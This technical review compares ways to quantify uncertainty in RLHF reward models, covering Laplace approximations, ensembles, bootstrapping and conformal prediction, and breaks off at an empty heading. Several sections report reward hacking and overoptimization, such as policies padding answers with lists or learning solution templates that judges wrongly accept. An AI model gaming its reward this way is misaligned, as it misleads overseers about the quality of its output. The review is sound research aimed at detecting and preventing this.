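Fiedler and Lucia (2023), in *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer*, prove that, in regression, the last-layer variance divided by the noise variance is a kind of distance between a new embedding and the training embeddings. If the new embedding is not a weighted combination of the training embeddings, with weights that sum to one, this distance depends largely on the ratio of prior variance to noise variance. Each training embedding is itself such a combination, so the training embeddings provide little information about the right ratio.

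In an example with three training points, raising the ratio above its best-fitting value barely worsened the fit to the training data but clearly improved predictions at new points. Raising it much further made those predictions worse. Fiedler and Lucia therefore choose the ratio on separate validation data. For a reward model, the validation pairs would need to differ in directions that the training pairs don't cover, but developers don't know in advance which new directions matter.

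### When is it fair to treat the encoder as fixed?

If training barely moves the encoder, new preference labels would barely change it either, so the last-layer interval leaves out little sampling variation. In the two-parameter example, full training gives the encoder parameter a standard error of 0.27. If a low learning rate and a short training run cut this to 0.02, coverage of the fixed-feature interval for the pair with q = −1 rises from 34% to about 94%. This is coverage of the average margin over many such short runs, which may be far from the true margin because an encoder that barely moves keeps its earlier errors.

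Whether fine-tuning barely changes the embeddings should be judged by its effect on margins. For example, a reward head might have 2,048 weights, each 0.1 or −0.1. If fine-tuning shifts every entry of an embedding difference by only 0.01, but always with the same sign as its weight, the margin increases by about 2, enough to raise a preference probability from 50% to almost 90%. In very wide networks, the reward can change a lot while each weight moves very little, so a linear approximation to the whole network can be accurate when treating the embedding as fixed is not.

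Treating the encoder as fixed is hardest to defend when developers fine-tune the whole network on a small preference dataset and then score unfamiliar responses. They can test this assumption by repeating the fine-tuning with different groups of annotators and comparing the reward margins on the response pairs they care about. If the margins vary much more than the last-layer standard errors would predict, the encoder accounts for a large share of the uncertainty.

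### The case for stopping at the last layer

Adding more uncertain layers often makes results worse. In *On Last-Layer Algorithms for Classification*, Brosse, Riquelme and colleagues (2020) compared four ways of sampling plausible weights, including dropout and the bootstrap, and applied each to the last layer alone and to the whole network. They ranked test images by confidence and measured how quickly errors accumulated as they accepted less confident predictions. The last-layer versions did 2% to 14% better than the full ones on CIFAR-10 and 6% to 19% better on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, they added up to three uncertain layers on top of a fixed network, and results varied by at most 7%.

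MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, was the exception. Applying dropout to only the last layer reduced the error score to 52% of the plain network's, and applying it to the whole network reduced it to 29%. Brosse and colleagues suggest that many different representations solve this easy task, so sampling several of them gives useful information. On the harder tasks, moving away from a good representation quickly made the predictions worse.

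Harrison and colleagues found a similar drawback. Learning a distribution over the encoder's weights as well as the head's lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 80.7% to 77.6% and didn't improve calibration. Their simpler version, which learns a distribution over only the head's weights, adds almost no computation to training. On frozen embeddings from OPT-175B, a large language model, it gave better-calibrated predictions about film reviews than an ordinary small network when there were few training examples.

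Last-layer Laplace itself was less reliable in their tests, cutting calibration error from 0.028 to 0.010 on CIFAR-10 but raising it from 0.107 to 0.210 on CIFAR-100. They also warn that training the encoder to maximize the probability of the training data, averaged over the head's posterior, can make that posterior far too narrow, although they saw less of this with small batches. Fiedler and Lucia recommend this objective because it pushes the embeddings of unfamiliar inputs away from those of the training data, but their evidence comes from small simulations.

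These results are good evidence for using the last layer alone to rank familiar predictions by confidence with little compute. They are weaker evidence that encoder uncertainty can be ignored in general, because Brosse and colleagues started every full-network version from the same trained network, and those versions mostly explored nearby weights. Preference data also leave most directions in a large encoder's parameter space undetermined, which is closer to their explanation for the MNIST results than to their explanation for the CIFAR-100 results.

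### Laplace over adapters in reward models

In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024), Yang, Robeyns and colleagues made an early attempt to include the encoder in a reward model's uncertainty. They fine-tuned a 70-million-parameter language model with LoRA, then applied the Laplace approximation to the adapter weights. The preference labels came from a 7-billion-parameter reward model, which also served as the gold reward, the stand-in for true quality.

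One experiment tested best-of-n, which keeps the response with the highest score, using 1,000 prompts and 12,500 responses to each, sampled from another language model. With the ordinary reward model, the gold reward of the chosen response rose at first but fell at large n. Subtracting a Laplace penalty, k times the standard error or the variance, from each score considerably reduced this decline. An ensemble of ordinary reward models also clearly beat a single one, and adding the Laplace penalty to the ensemble helped further.

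This is evidence that the uncertainty was higher for responses that the reward model overrated. It doesn't show that the standard errors were the right size, because halving all of them and doubling k would lead to the same choices. Yang and colleagues' formula for ensembles is also questionable as a measure of uncertainty. They treat the members' errors as independent, so averaging five members with standard errors of 0.5 gives a standard error of 0.22. But the members learn from the same preference data and share many errors, and the formula leaves out any disagreement between their average scores.

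Later tests of adapter methods have been less favorable to Laplace. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) compared it with newer methods on question answering, using Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Laplace gave inconsistent results across datasets, and its memory use grew much faster with model size than the other methods' did. When they used uncertainty to choose which examples to label, Laplace was the only Bayesian method that didn't improve on ordinary fine-tuning in log-likelihood. They suspect the training sets were too small to estimate the curvature well.

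Temperature scaling, which takes little compute, divides a model's outputs by one number chosen on validation data. It was often about as well calibrated as the newer Bayesian adapters. Samplawski and colleagues found the clearest gains from Bayesian methods when there was little training data, and the differences between all the methods shrank as the training set grew. Reward models are often trained on tens of thousands of comparisons or more, so the gain on pairs similar to the training data may be small.

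Temperature scaling can't replace an interval because it scales every margin by the same factor. Two pairs with the same margin still get the same probability, even if the training data covered one thoroughly and the other not at all. Some Bayesian reward models also have no posterior over weights. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) train a network to output a distribution over the preference probability directly.

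## Do ensembles capture uncertainty about the embedding?

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained for the same task. Its uncertainty estimate is the spread of the members' scores, usually their standard deviation. Ensembles are the most common way to quantify reward uncertainty in the literature that *RewardUQ* reviews. Their advantage over last-layer methods is that each member can have its own encoder, so two responses that share an embedding in one member may have different embeddings in another. But the spread reflects only errors that differ between members, and developers often vary only the parts that take little compute to retrain.

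### What differs between the members

| What varies | Error the spread can reveal | Error it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of linear heads on one embedding | Gaps in the coverage of the comparisons, on a scale set by the starting weights | Label noise and all encoder error |
| LoRA adapters | Different ways of fine-tuning the encoder, within the adapters' limited rank | Label noise and errors in the frozen pretrained weights |
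| Fine-tuning seeds | The arbitrary choice among networks that fit the comparisons about equally well | Label noise and errors inherited from pretraining |
| Bootstrap samples of the comparisons | Sampling noise in the pairs and labels, for whatever parts are retrained | Annotators' shared biases and errors inherited from pretraining |
| Pretraining seeds | Chance differences between pretrained encoders | Errors due to the architecture, the text corpus or the preference data |

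*RewardUQ* lists five papers that use ensembles of heads and five that use ensembles of adapters. Ensembles of linear heads capture the least uncertainty about the embedding. The gradient of the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood is a weighted sum of embedding differences, so plain gradient descent never changes a head's weights along directions in which no training pair differs. In the other directions, the loss normally has a single minimum, which every head approaches.

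In the earlier example, the standard errors for a one-unit difference in detail and in the use of tables were 0.1 and 0.5. Fully trained heads would agree on both, so their spread would be zero. On a third coordinate that never varied within a pair, the spread would equal the standard deviation of the random starting weights, which plays the same role as τ in last-layer Laplace. Weight decay would remove that spread too. *RewardUQ* keeps its heads different by penalizing each one's distance from its own starting weights.

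Heads can also disagree because they haven't finished training. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, report that ten "independently trained" reward models gave widely different scores to the same answers. In their appendix, they explain that the ten models are linear heads on one shared encoder. They trained a Gemma-2B model with one head, froze the encoder, added nine new heads and trained all ten for half a pass through the data. The variance of the ten scores averaged more than 4 on each of four benchmark sets. The margins between answers also varied substantially, so the heads differed by more than a constant added to every score.

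Their training settings suggest another explanation, which is that much of this disagreement may be left over from random initialization. The Adam optimizer moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. Over 2,060 steps, with a learning rate that started at 0.00001 and decayed, a weight could move by only about 0.01, which is about the size of a typical random starting weight in a layer with 2,048 inputs.

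### A standard deviation across seeds isn't a standard error

A standard error describes how much an estimate would change with a new sample of comparisons. Fine-tuning seeds change the head's starting weights and the order of the data, but every member still learns from the same comparisons and the same noisy labels. If m̂ is one member's margin and D is the dataset, the total variance is

Var(m̂) = Var[E(m̂ | D)] + E[Var(m̂ | D)].

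An ensemble of seeds estimates only the last term, the seed noise. Suppose new data would shift a margin with a standard deviation of 0.4, and new seeds would shift it with a standard deviation of 0.2. Averaging many seeds removes the seed noise but leaves the data noise of 0.4. An interval of ±1.96 × 0.2 around the average then covers the target about 67% of the time. Dividing the spread by the square root of the number of members, as one would for the standard error of an average, lowers coverage to about 33% with five members.

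A small ensemble would also give only a rough estimate of the variation, even if its members varied as much as estimates from new datasets would. The table assumes normal errors and an interval of 1.96 sample standard deviations around a separate estimate from the full data.

| Members | 95% range for the true standard deviation if the observed one is 1 | Coverage of the nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
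| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 81% |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 88% |
| 8 | 0.66 to 2.0 | 91% |

Replacing 1.96 with a t-distribution quantile (4.30 for three members, 2.78 for five) would correct for the small number of members but not for the missing source of variation.

The arbitrary constants discussed earlier have the opposite effect: they inflate the spread of scores, though not of margins. If five members agree on every margin for a prompt but their scores are shifted by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the standard deviation of the scores is 1.58. The score from the member shifted by −2 is always the lowest, so an ensemble that takes the lowest score for each response acts like a single model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) uses the same centering penalty as *RewardUQ*, but the penalty can't guarantee centered scores on new prompts.

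### Bootstrapping the whole training pipeline

The bootstrap described earlier, which retrains both the encoder and the head on resampled annotators or prompts, supplies the variation that seeds leave out. The reason it works is easiest to see with a frozen encoder. A bootstrap sample gives comparison i a weight wᵢ, the number of times it was drawn, which has mean 1 and variance close to 1. Refitting the head changes it by approximately

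H⁻¹ Σᵢ (wᵢ − 1)[zᵢ − σ(θ̂ᵀΔᵢ)]Δᵢ.

If comparisons are independent, this expression has the sandwich variance H⁻¹JH⁻¹. In the earlier two-parameter model, retraining the encoder as well would raise the standard error for the pair with q = 0 from 0.10 to about 0.19.

A useful estimate may need fewer than the 200 training runs mentioned earlier. With 25 runs, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 14%, and a nominal 95% interval covers the true value about 94% of the time if the other assumptions hold. If each run also gets a new seed, the spread includes seed noise, which is appropriate when the released model comes from a single run. Developers can separate seed noise from sampling noise by training with two seeds on each bootstrap sample and comparing the variation within and between samples.

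The bootstrap also has weaknesses when applied to neural networks. Each bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct annotators or prompts, so the retrained networks may be systematically worse than the released one, and they may memorize repeated comparisons. The usual theory also assumes that the estimate changes smoothly with the data, which isn't guaranteed when many changes to a network's weights barely affect the loss.

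### Spread and error in summarization models

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) combined resampling with different starting weights. Gleave and Irving started every ensemble member from the same pretrained language model, gave it a new random final layer, and fine-tuned the entire network on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. For each member, they gave every comparison a weight of 0 or 2 with equal probability. These comparison weights have mean 1 and variance 1, like those of the ordinary bootstrap, so in a regular regression they would produce a spread of the right size.

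They used the spread to choose which comparisons to label. At each step, the program drew 16 comparisons and picked the one on which the members' predicted probabilities varied most, up to a total of 4,096. The resulting 417-million-parameter model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

This could have happened because no comparison was much more informative than another, so they also tested the spread directly. They trained a reward model on all the human data and used it to generate new labels, so they knew the true preference probability for every pair. Across test pairs, the rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. Resampling the data raised the correlation slightly, but not significantly. The average predictions were still well calibrated.

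Gleave and Irving conclude that the uncertainty estimates were poor, probably because all the members started from one pretrained model. The correlation alone is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because even a perfect standard error gives only the typical size of an error, and the actual error on a given pair can be small by luck. If the true standard errors of 95% of the pairs lay within a sevenfold range and the errors were normal, a perfect ensemble would have a rank correlation of only about 0.4 between its spread and the size of its errors. The experiment shows that the spread ranked errors imperfectly, but not whether intervals built from it would be too narrow. The labels also came from another reward model, so errors that it shared with the ensemble weren't counted.

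### Ensembles against overoptimization

Later researchers mostly asked whether ensembles prevent overoptimization, in which a language model keeps raising the reward model's score while the true quality of its responses stalls or falls. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts with it. In one version of the experiment, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. They then trained five smaller reward models on the same data with different seeds.

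They compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, all three beat the average single model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean still led to overoptimization, but the two conservative rules did not.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The conservative rules reduced it, but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which considerably reduced performance.

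These results show that disagreement between seeds can identify responses that a single model overrates, but not that the spread has the right size. All five members learned from the same flipped labels, so the spread left out the variation that a new set of labels would cause. The lowest of five scores also isn't a 95% lower bound. Even if the true reward behaved like a sixth draw from the same distribution as the members' scores, it would fall below all five with probability 1/6. Under that assumption, a 95% bound would require 19 members.

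### Different pretraining helps, but members still share errors

Eisenstein and colleagues tested Gleave and Irving's explanation by varying the pretraining. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, using different starting weights and different samples of the same text corpus. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

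On held-out data from the training distribution, the reward models performed similarly. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, their accuracy on Reddit summaries was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when one model picked the best of n responses, models with a different pretraining seed rated its choices much lower than models with the same pretraining seed did. Given 16 responses, two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed about which was best more than half the time. Disagreement also grew when a language model was trained against one of the reward models.

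This is the best evidence that uncertainty about the representation matters and that fine-tuning seeds understate it. Eisenstein and colleagues make the same criticism of Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic methods and of AdvPO. Both account for the finite number of preference pairs but not for uncertainty about the pretrained representations.

Varying the pretraining also improved the chosen responses. For the largest models on Reddit summaries, best-of-n responses chosen by the average of five reward models beat the original language model's responses 90% of the time when the reward models had different pretraining seeds, and 87.3% of the time when only their fine-tuning seeds differed. Responses chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time. The judge for these comparisons was a larger T5 model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the reward models' errors.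 After reinforcement learning, measured overoptimization was greater with a separate judge based on PaLM 2 than with the T5 judge.

Some errors remained in every ensemble. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against the pretraining ensemble, about half of its answers became lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages. When they trained for factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and dropped numbers. The members mostly erred in the same direction, so their disagreement was a poor indicator of these errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but that far from the training data, all members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

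### More members don't remove a shared bias

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe the limit with a simple model. If member j's error is c + uⱼ, where c is common to all J members and the uⱼ are independent with equal variance, then

variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J, and

expected disagreement = [(J − 1)/J] Var(u),

where disagreement is the average squared distance of the members from their mean. The common error c doesn't appear in the disagreement at all. Scores alone cannot reveal it, because adding any function h(x, y) to the true quality and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged.

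Afrin and Shihab estimate that four real reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. This corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56 between their errors, at which even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.8. The estimate may be too pessimistic, because they measured errors against another reward model. They prove that random noise in such a reference looks exactly like an error shared by all the models being evaluated.

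*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) analyzes a language model trained on the average of n reward models, treated as independent draws from a distribution of training runs with mean reward r̄. As n grows, the true reward that the optimally trained language model achieves converges to what it would achieve if trained on r̄, with an error that shrinks like 1/√n. If r̄ is the true reward, a large ensemble therefore approaches the result of training on the true reward, but any bias the reward models share remains in r̄, and adding more of them doesn't remove it.

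Suppose every reward model in an ensemble overrates answers formatted as lists by 0.5 and also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2. Averaging five models reduces the standard deviation of the random error to 0.09, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.02. The shared error stays at 0.5, so an interval that shrinks with the random error narrows around a reward that is about 0.5 too high.

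Which errors count as bias depends on what varies between training runs. If an ensemble varies only the fine-tuning seed, r̄ is the average reward over seeds for one dataset and one pretrained model. The bias then includes the sampling error in that dataset and the errors of that pretrained model, and adding seeds reduces neither. Resampling the comparisons or varying the pretraining makes some of this error visible as spread across the ensemble.

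The theorem gives a rate of convergence, but its constant is far too large for a practical error bound. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the penalty for departing from the original language model has a weight of 0.1, the worst-case constant is about 5 billion. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no experiments on ensembles.

Using different model families doesn't always prevent shared errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model to write solutions that other language models would judge correct, using their probability of answering "Yes" as the reward. When the reward was averaged across Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral judges, training still collapsed late, just as it had with a single judge. The language model had learned reasoning templates that most of the judges accepted even when the solution was wrong. These judges weren't trained on preference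 comparisons, and the reward ignored their disagreement, so the result is better evidence about averaging than about penalizing disagreement.

### Can an ensemble help without giving a valid interval?

Defenders of ensembles can reply that a language model needs a better reward, not a correct confidence interval. There is good evidence for this. Afrin and Shihab had reward models choose among 32 answers to each of 120 math problems, with an exact check of the final answer. Using five models instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The language model that wrote the answers was weak, and only 41% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32.

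Much of the benefit of ensembles seems to come from averaging, which cancels some of the individual models' errors without using the spread of their scores. In the same test, subtracting an uncertainty penalty was not clearly better than taking the plain mean. Eisenstein and colleagues also found small differences between ways of combining scores, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. The main evidence here that penalizing disagreement helps more than averaging alone comes from Coste and colleagues' experiments with noisy labels.

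A successful penalty still wouldn't show that the ensemble captures uncertainty about the embedding. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) compared three full reward models with three linear heads on one shared encoder, using the lowest score in each ensemble as the reward. Policies trained against the two ensembles reached similar gold rewards during reinforcement learning. Heads on one encoder cannot disagree about which of two responses with the same embedding is better, so protection against overoptimization in this experiment didn't depend on that kind of disagreement.

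A reward model can even provide protection without any measure of uncertainty. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained a reward model with several specialized subnetworks, then merged them into one ordinary network that gives only a single score. In reinforcement learning with a small language model, versions trained with four or six active subnetworks generally led to higher gold rewards than ensembles of four models trained with different seeds. The gold reward came from a larger model trained on the same preference data, so the comparison may have missed errors that the gold model shared with the reward models.

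The reply doesn't apply to tests of whether one response is better than another, or to lower bounds with a stated probability of being right. Both uses require a spread of the right size and a measurement of the members' common error against labels from outside the ensemble. Afrin and Shihab tried this on math problems, using exact answers to bound the variance of the ensemble average's error. With 80 pairs of answers, the bound was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that they would need about 100,000 pairs.

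## What does conformal prediction guarantee for a reward model?

Laplace approximations and ensembles are attempts to model where a reward model's errors come from. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed in the 1990s, instead measures the size of the finished model's errors on held-out data and makes new intervals wide enough to cover most errors of that size.

### Calibrating on held-out ratings

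Suppose annotators have rated individual responses and a reward model predicts the ratings. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, describe a fast version of the method, split conformal prediction. A 95% interval takes four steps:

1. Train the encoder and the head on one part of the data, then freeze both.
2. Score m other rated responses, the calibration set, and record the absolute difference between each rating and its score.
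3. Sort these errors and find the one in position 0.95(m + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new response, report its score ± q.

With 1,000 calibration responses, q is the 951st smallest error. If q is 1.3, a response with a score of 2.4 gets an interval from 1.1 to 3.7.

The guarantee requires the new example to be exchangeable with the calibration data, meaning that every ordering of the m + 1 examples is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to take any position when the m + 1 errors are sorted, so it is at most q with probability at least 95%. If no errors are tied, this probability is also at most 95% + 1/(m + 1). With fewer than 19 calibration responses, the position in step 3 is greater than m, so the interval is infinite.

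This proof holds for any encoder, whether it was pretrained on text, trained on other preference data or trained jointly with the head, and even if it memorized its training labels. The guarantee holds conditional on the training data, so a poor encoder makes the calibration errors larger and the interval wider, but doesn't reduce coverage. Splitting the data to fit a new reward head also avoids using labels twice, but it still relies on a large-sample approximation that is doubtful for 2,048 weights.

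The calibration data must not be used in training, even to choose when to stop. If the calibration set contains ten responses to each of 100 prompts, a response to a new prompt isn't exchangeable with them, because responses to the same prompt are dependent. Keeping one random response per prompt fixes this but leaves only 100 calibration points.

### The interval covers a rating, not the reward

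A 95% conformal interval is built to contain a new rating 95% of the time, so its width includes the disagreement between annotators. If ratings vary normally around their average with a standard deviation of 1, even a model that predicts every average perfectly needs an interval of ±1.96. More data won't narrow it. A wide conformal interval may therefore mean that people disagree about a response, even if the reward model predicts its average rating accurately.

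The interval can also miss the average rating. Suppose 96% of annotators give a response a 4 and the rest give it a 0. A set containing only the rating 4 covers 96% of the ratings but not their average, 3.84. If all annotators overrate answers formatted as lists, the calibration errors don't reflect this bias, because the ratings and predictions share it.

*Beyond Prediction* (Zheng, Zhou and Zhu, 2026) notes that standard conformal prediction needs calibration data in which the target is observed, and that covering an unobserved quantity is impossible without a further assumption about how it relates to the data.

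### With preferences, the set is often "both"

For a comparison, the outcome is a choice rather than a number, so the calibration error can be one minus the probability the model gave to the response the annotator picked. The prediction set for a new pair then contains each response whose predicted probability of winning is above a cutoff. The set can contain either response or both. It can be empty only if the model's accuracy on the calibration choices is at about the nominal coverage level or higher.

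Suppose the favored response wins 99% of the time in a third of pairs, 80% in another third and 60% in the rest, and that the model predicts these probabilities exactly.

| Probability that the favored response wins | 95% set | 90% set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Favored response | Favored response |
| 0.80 | Both | Favored response |
| 0.60 | Both | Both |

At the 95% level, two thirds of the sets contain both responses even though the model is perfect.

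Conformal sets look less informative on real preference data. In *LatentCP-DPO*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on HelpSteer2, a dataset of human preferences, and built 90% sets from 500 calibration pairs. The sets contained the annotators' choice in 89.0% of 1,200 test pairs, which is within sampling error of 90%. The model picked the right response in only about 60% of pairs, so none of the sets were empty. Since the sets contained 1.66 responses on average, about 66% of them must have included both responses.

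A set that contains both responses can't be wrong, so all the misses came from the 34% of pairs where the set contained only one. The misses were 11% of all pairs, so single-response sets were wrong about a third of the time.

### Coverage on average

Conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, the average over all inputs, so coverage can still be low for some kinds of input. A method that covers 99% of ratings on ordinary prompts and 59% on medical prompts has 95% coverage if a tenth of the prompts are medical. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives an example from drug discovery, where a method can have the right coverage on average while underestimating the uncertainty for the most promising compounds. The equivalent for a reward model would be underestimating the uncertainty for the responses with the highest scores.

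Conditional coverage would mean that the interval contains the rating 95% of the time for each prompt and response separately. Tibshirani and colleagues describe earlier proofs that any method achieving this for all possible distributions must produce intervals of infinite expected length at essentially every input. This is roughly because a particular response will almost never have appeared in the calibration set, so without further assumptions its ratings could be anything.

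As a compromise, Gibbs and colleagues guarantee coverage for each of several groups that the user chooses in advance, even if the groups overlap. With 20 groups and 10,000 calibration points, their method's coverage for a group that makes up 10% of the data is between 95% and 97%. For a group that makes up 1%, coverage is still at least 95%, but the upper limit exceeds 100%, so the intervals may be far too wide. Developers would also have to think of the group beforehand, and it's hard to list the ways a reward model might be wrong.

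The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, points out that in large samples, about half of all calibration sets give coverage below the nominal level. This matters little with 1,000 calibration points, since coverage is usually within about 1.4 percentage points of the nominal 95%. It matters more when the calibration relies on few points.

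### UARM calibrates quantiles of dataset ratings

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction to reward models in a method called UARM. The observed reward is the helpfulness rating in HelpSteer, the overall score in UltraFeedback and the severity level in PKU-SafeRLHF.

Their model predicts many quantiles of the rating instead of one score. The quantiles divide the scale into bins, each of which should contain the rating with equal probability, and the median serves as the reward. For each calibration response, Pan and colleagues take the narrowest block of each number of adjacent bins and record the smallest number whose block contains the actual rating. They sort these counts as in step 3 and use the resulting number of bins for every new response. If 20 bins were perfectly calibrated, a 90% interval would need about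 18 of them. The bins are wider when the rating is harder to predict, so the interval's width varies between responses, unlike that of score ± q.

Marginal coverage follows from the same argument about ranks. Pan and colleagues also prove approximate conditional coverage, but they assume that the predicted quantiles converge to the true ones. That assumption brings back the dependence on the encoder. If two responses have the same embedding but different distributions of ratings, no head on that embedding can predict the right quantiles for both.

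Pan and colleagues do not report measured coverage. They ranked test responses by uncertainty and measured prediction error on the more certain half. UARM explained 54.3% of the variance in ratings on HelpSteer, compared with 52.7% for the best alternative. The figures were 79.4% and 77.0% on UltraFeedback, and 98.5% and 95.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF. This is decent evidence that the widths help find ratings that are easy to predict, although better medians would also have improved the results. Doubling the width of every interval would not have changed the results, because the ranking would have stayed the same.

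The paper contains no reinforcement learning results, although its abstract claims less reward hacking and better alignment. Pan and colleagues leave that evaluation to future work. They plan to modify GRPO, a training method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. They would treat the width of UARM's intervals as noise in the reward and give uncertain responses less influence.

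This could discard good information, because UARM treats disagreement between annotators as error in the predicted median. Suppose the model predicts every median perfectly, ratings vary around the medians with a standard deviation of 1, and the medians in a group also have a standard deviation of 1. A 90% interval is then 3.29 wide. UARM divides this full width by 1.645, which gives a noise standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. It subtracts the noise variance of 4 from the group's variance of 1 and sets the remaining signal to nearly zero. The group would hardly affect training, although the model ranked its responses perfectly. Dividing by 3.29 instead would give the correct noise variance of 1, but subtracting that from the group's variance would still leave zero.

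### From preference outcomes to reward margins

Zheng and colleagues show how to apply conformal prediction to an unobserved quantity by also assuming a known formula for how that quantity produces the observed outcomes. They build a conformal set for the outcome, then keep every value of the unobserved quantity that would make an outcome in that set sufficiently probable.

LatentCP-DPO uses the Bradley-Terry model as this formula. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), in which developers train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The implied reward of a response is proportional to how much training has raised its log probability. Liu, Xu and colleagues train a first model this way, then use separate comparisons to build a preference set with miss rate γ. To cover the true margin with a miss rate of at most α, where α is larger than γ, they keep every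 margin for which

probability of an outcome in the set ≥ 1 − γ/α.

Averaged over pairs, an outcome generated by the true margin falls outside the set with probability at most γ. By Markov's inequality, the probability for a given pair exceeds γ/α in at most a fraction α of pairs. The method discards the true margin only in those pairs.

With α = 0.05, for 95% coverage of the margin, and γ = 0.01, the required probability is 0.8. If the 99% preference set contains only the first response, the method keeps all margins of at least log 4 ≈ 1.39, and if it contains only the second, all margins of at most −1.39. If it contains both, the method keeps every margin, so it doesn't give even a one-sided bound. The method never produces a finite interval for a margin, because one comparison outcome can show that a response is probably better but can't limit how much better.

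The guarantee also depends on the Bradley-Terry model. Let Δ be the average gap between annotators' actual preference probabilities and those that the true margins imply. The miss rate is then at most

α(1 + Δ/γ).

For the inattentive annotators described earlier, Δ is about 0.19. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, the bound allows a miss rate of up to 99%, so it guarantees almost nothing. Actual coverage would be fine, but only because a good 99% preference set would contain both responses for every pair. As with the true reward, more labels of the same kind can't reveal Δ.

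In a simulation, Liu, Xu and colleagues assigned rewards to six responses per prompt and generated rankings from the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. Their nominal 70% sets contained the assigned rewards 97.5% of the time, and 98.0% of the time when they swapped two neighboring responses in 10% of the rankings. Coverage stayed above 70% under this mild violation of the model, but the sets were much larger than that level required.

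The prediction sets for real rankings are also large. On Nectar, a dataset of ranked responses, a set with 75% nominal coverage contained 256 of the 720 possible orders of six responses. At 99% nominal coverage, only 0.15% of prompts had any pair of responses that kept the same order in every ranking in the set.

LatentCP-DPO may be more useful as protection against overfitting. After Liu, Xu and colleagues flipped 20% of the preference labels, ordinary DPO's test accuracy fell from 57.1% to 54.1% between the fourth and eighth passes through the data, while LatentCP-DPO's stayed near 57.4%. But when a preference set contains both responses, the training objective favors giving them equal rewards, and Liu, Xu and colleagues prove that the resulting bias can remain no matter how many unlabeled prompts they add. *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (2026) is simpler and uses conformal uncertainty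 only to weight the training loss.

### Reweighting for a new distribution

Training against a reward model changes the language model's responses, so they are no longer exchangeable with the calibration set. Tibshirani and colleagues handle covariate shift, where the inputs change but the outcomes for a given input don't. For a reward model, this means that the responses change but annotators would rate any given response as before.

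Each calibration response gets a weight w, which is its probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. In place of a simple count, error i then has the share

wᵢ/(w₁ + … + w_m + w_new),

where w_new is the new response's own weight. Its error is unknown, so its share goes to an infinite error. The value q is now the smallest error at which the shares add up to 95%. If the new response's own share is more than 5%, the interval is infinite.

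Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from airfoils, with five covariates. After they shifted the covariates, ordinary 90% intervals covered only 82.2% of outcomes. The correct weights restored coverage to 90.8%, and weights estimated from unlabeled data gave 91.0%. Coverage varied more between repetitions, because a few heavily weighted points dominated the calculation. A common rule of thumb for the number of points that effectively count is

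(Σ wᵢ)²/Σ wᵢ².

*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (Taufiq, Ton et al., 2022) extends the method to a change of policy, the rule that chooses an action. The extended method predicts the outcome before the action is known, so its weights compare how probable each outcome is under the old and new policies. Computing these weights requires an estimated model of outcomes. The paper proves that errors in the weights can lower coverage by at most half their average absolute size.

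If the response is already known, the weight simplifies to the response's probability under the new language model divided by its probability under the old one. A developer who has both models can compute this ratio, but it may be very large. If a response has 500 tokens and the new model makes each one 5% more probable, the weight is 1.05⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 billion. One such response in the calibration set would have nearly all the total weight.

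### What best-of-n leaves of 1,000 ratings

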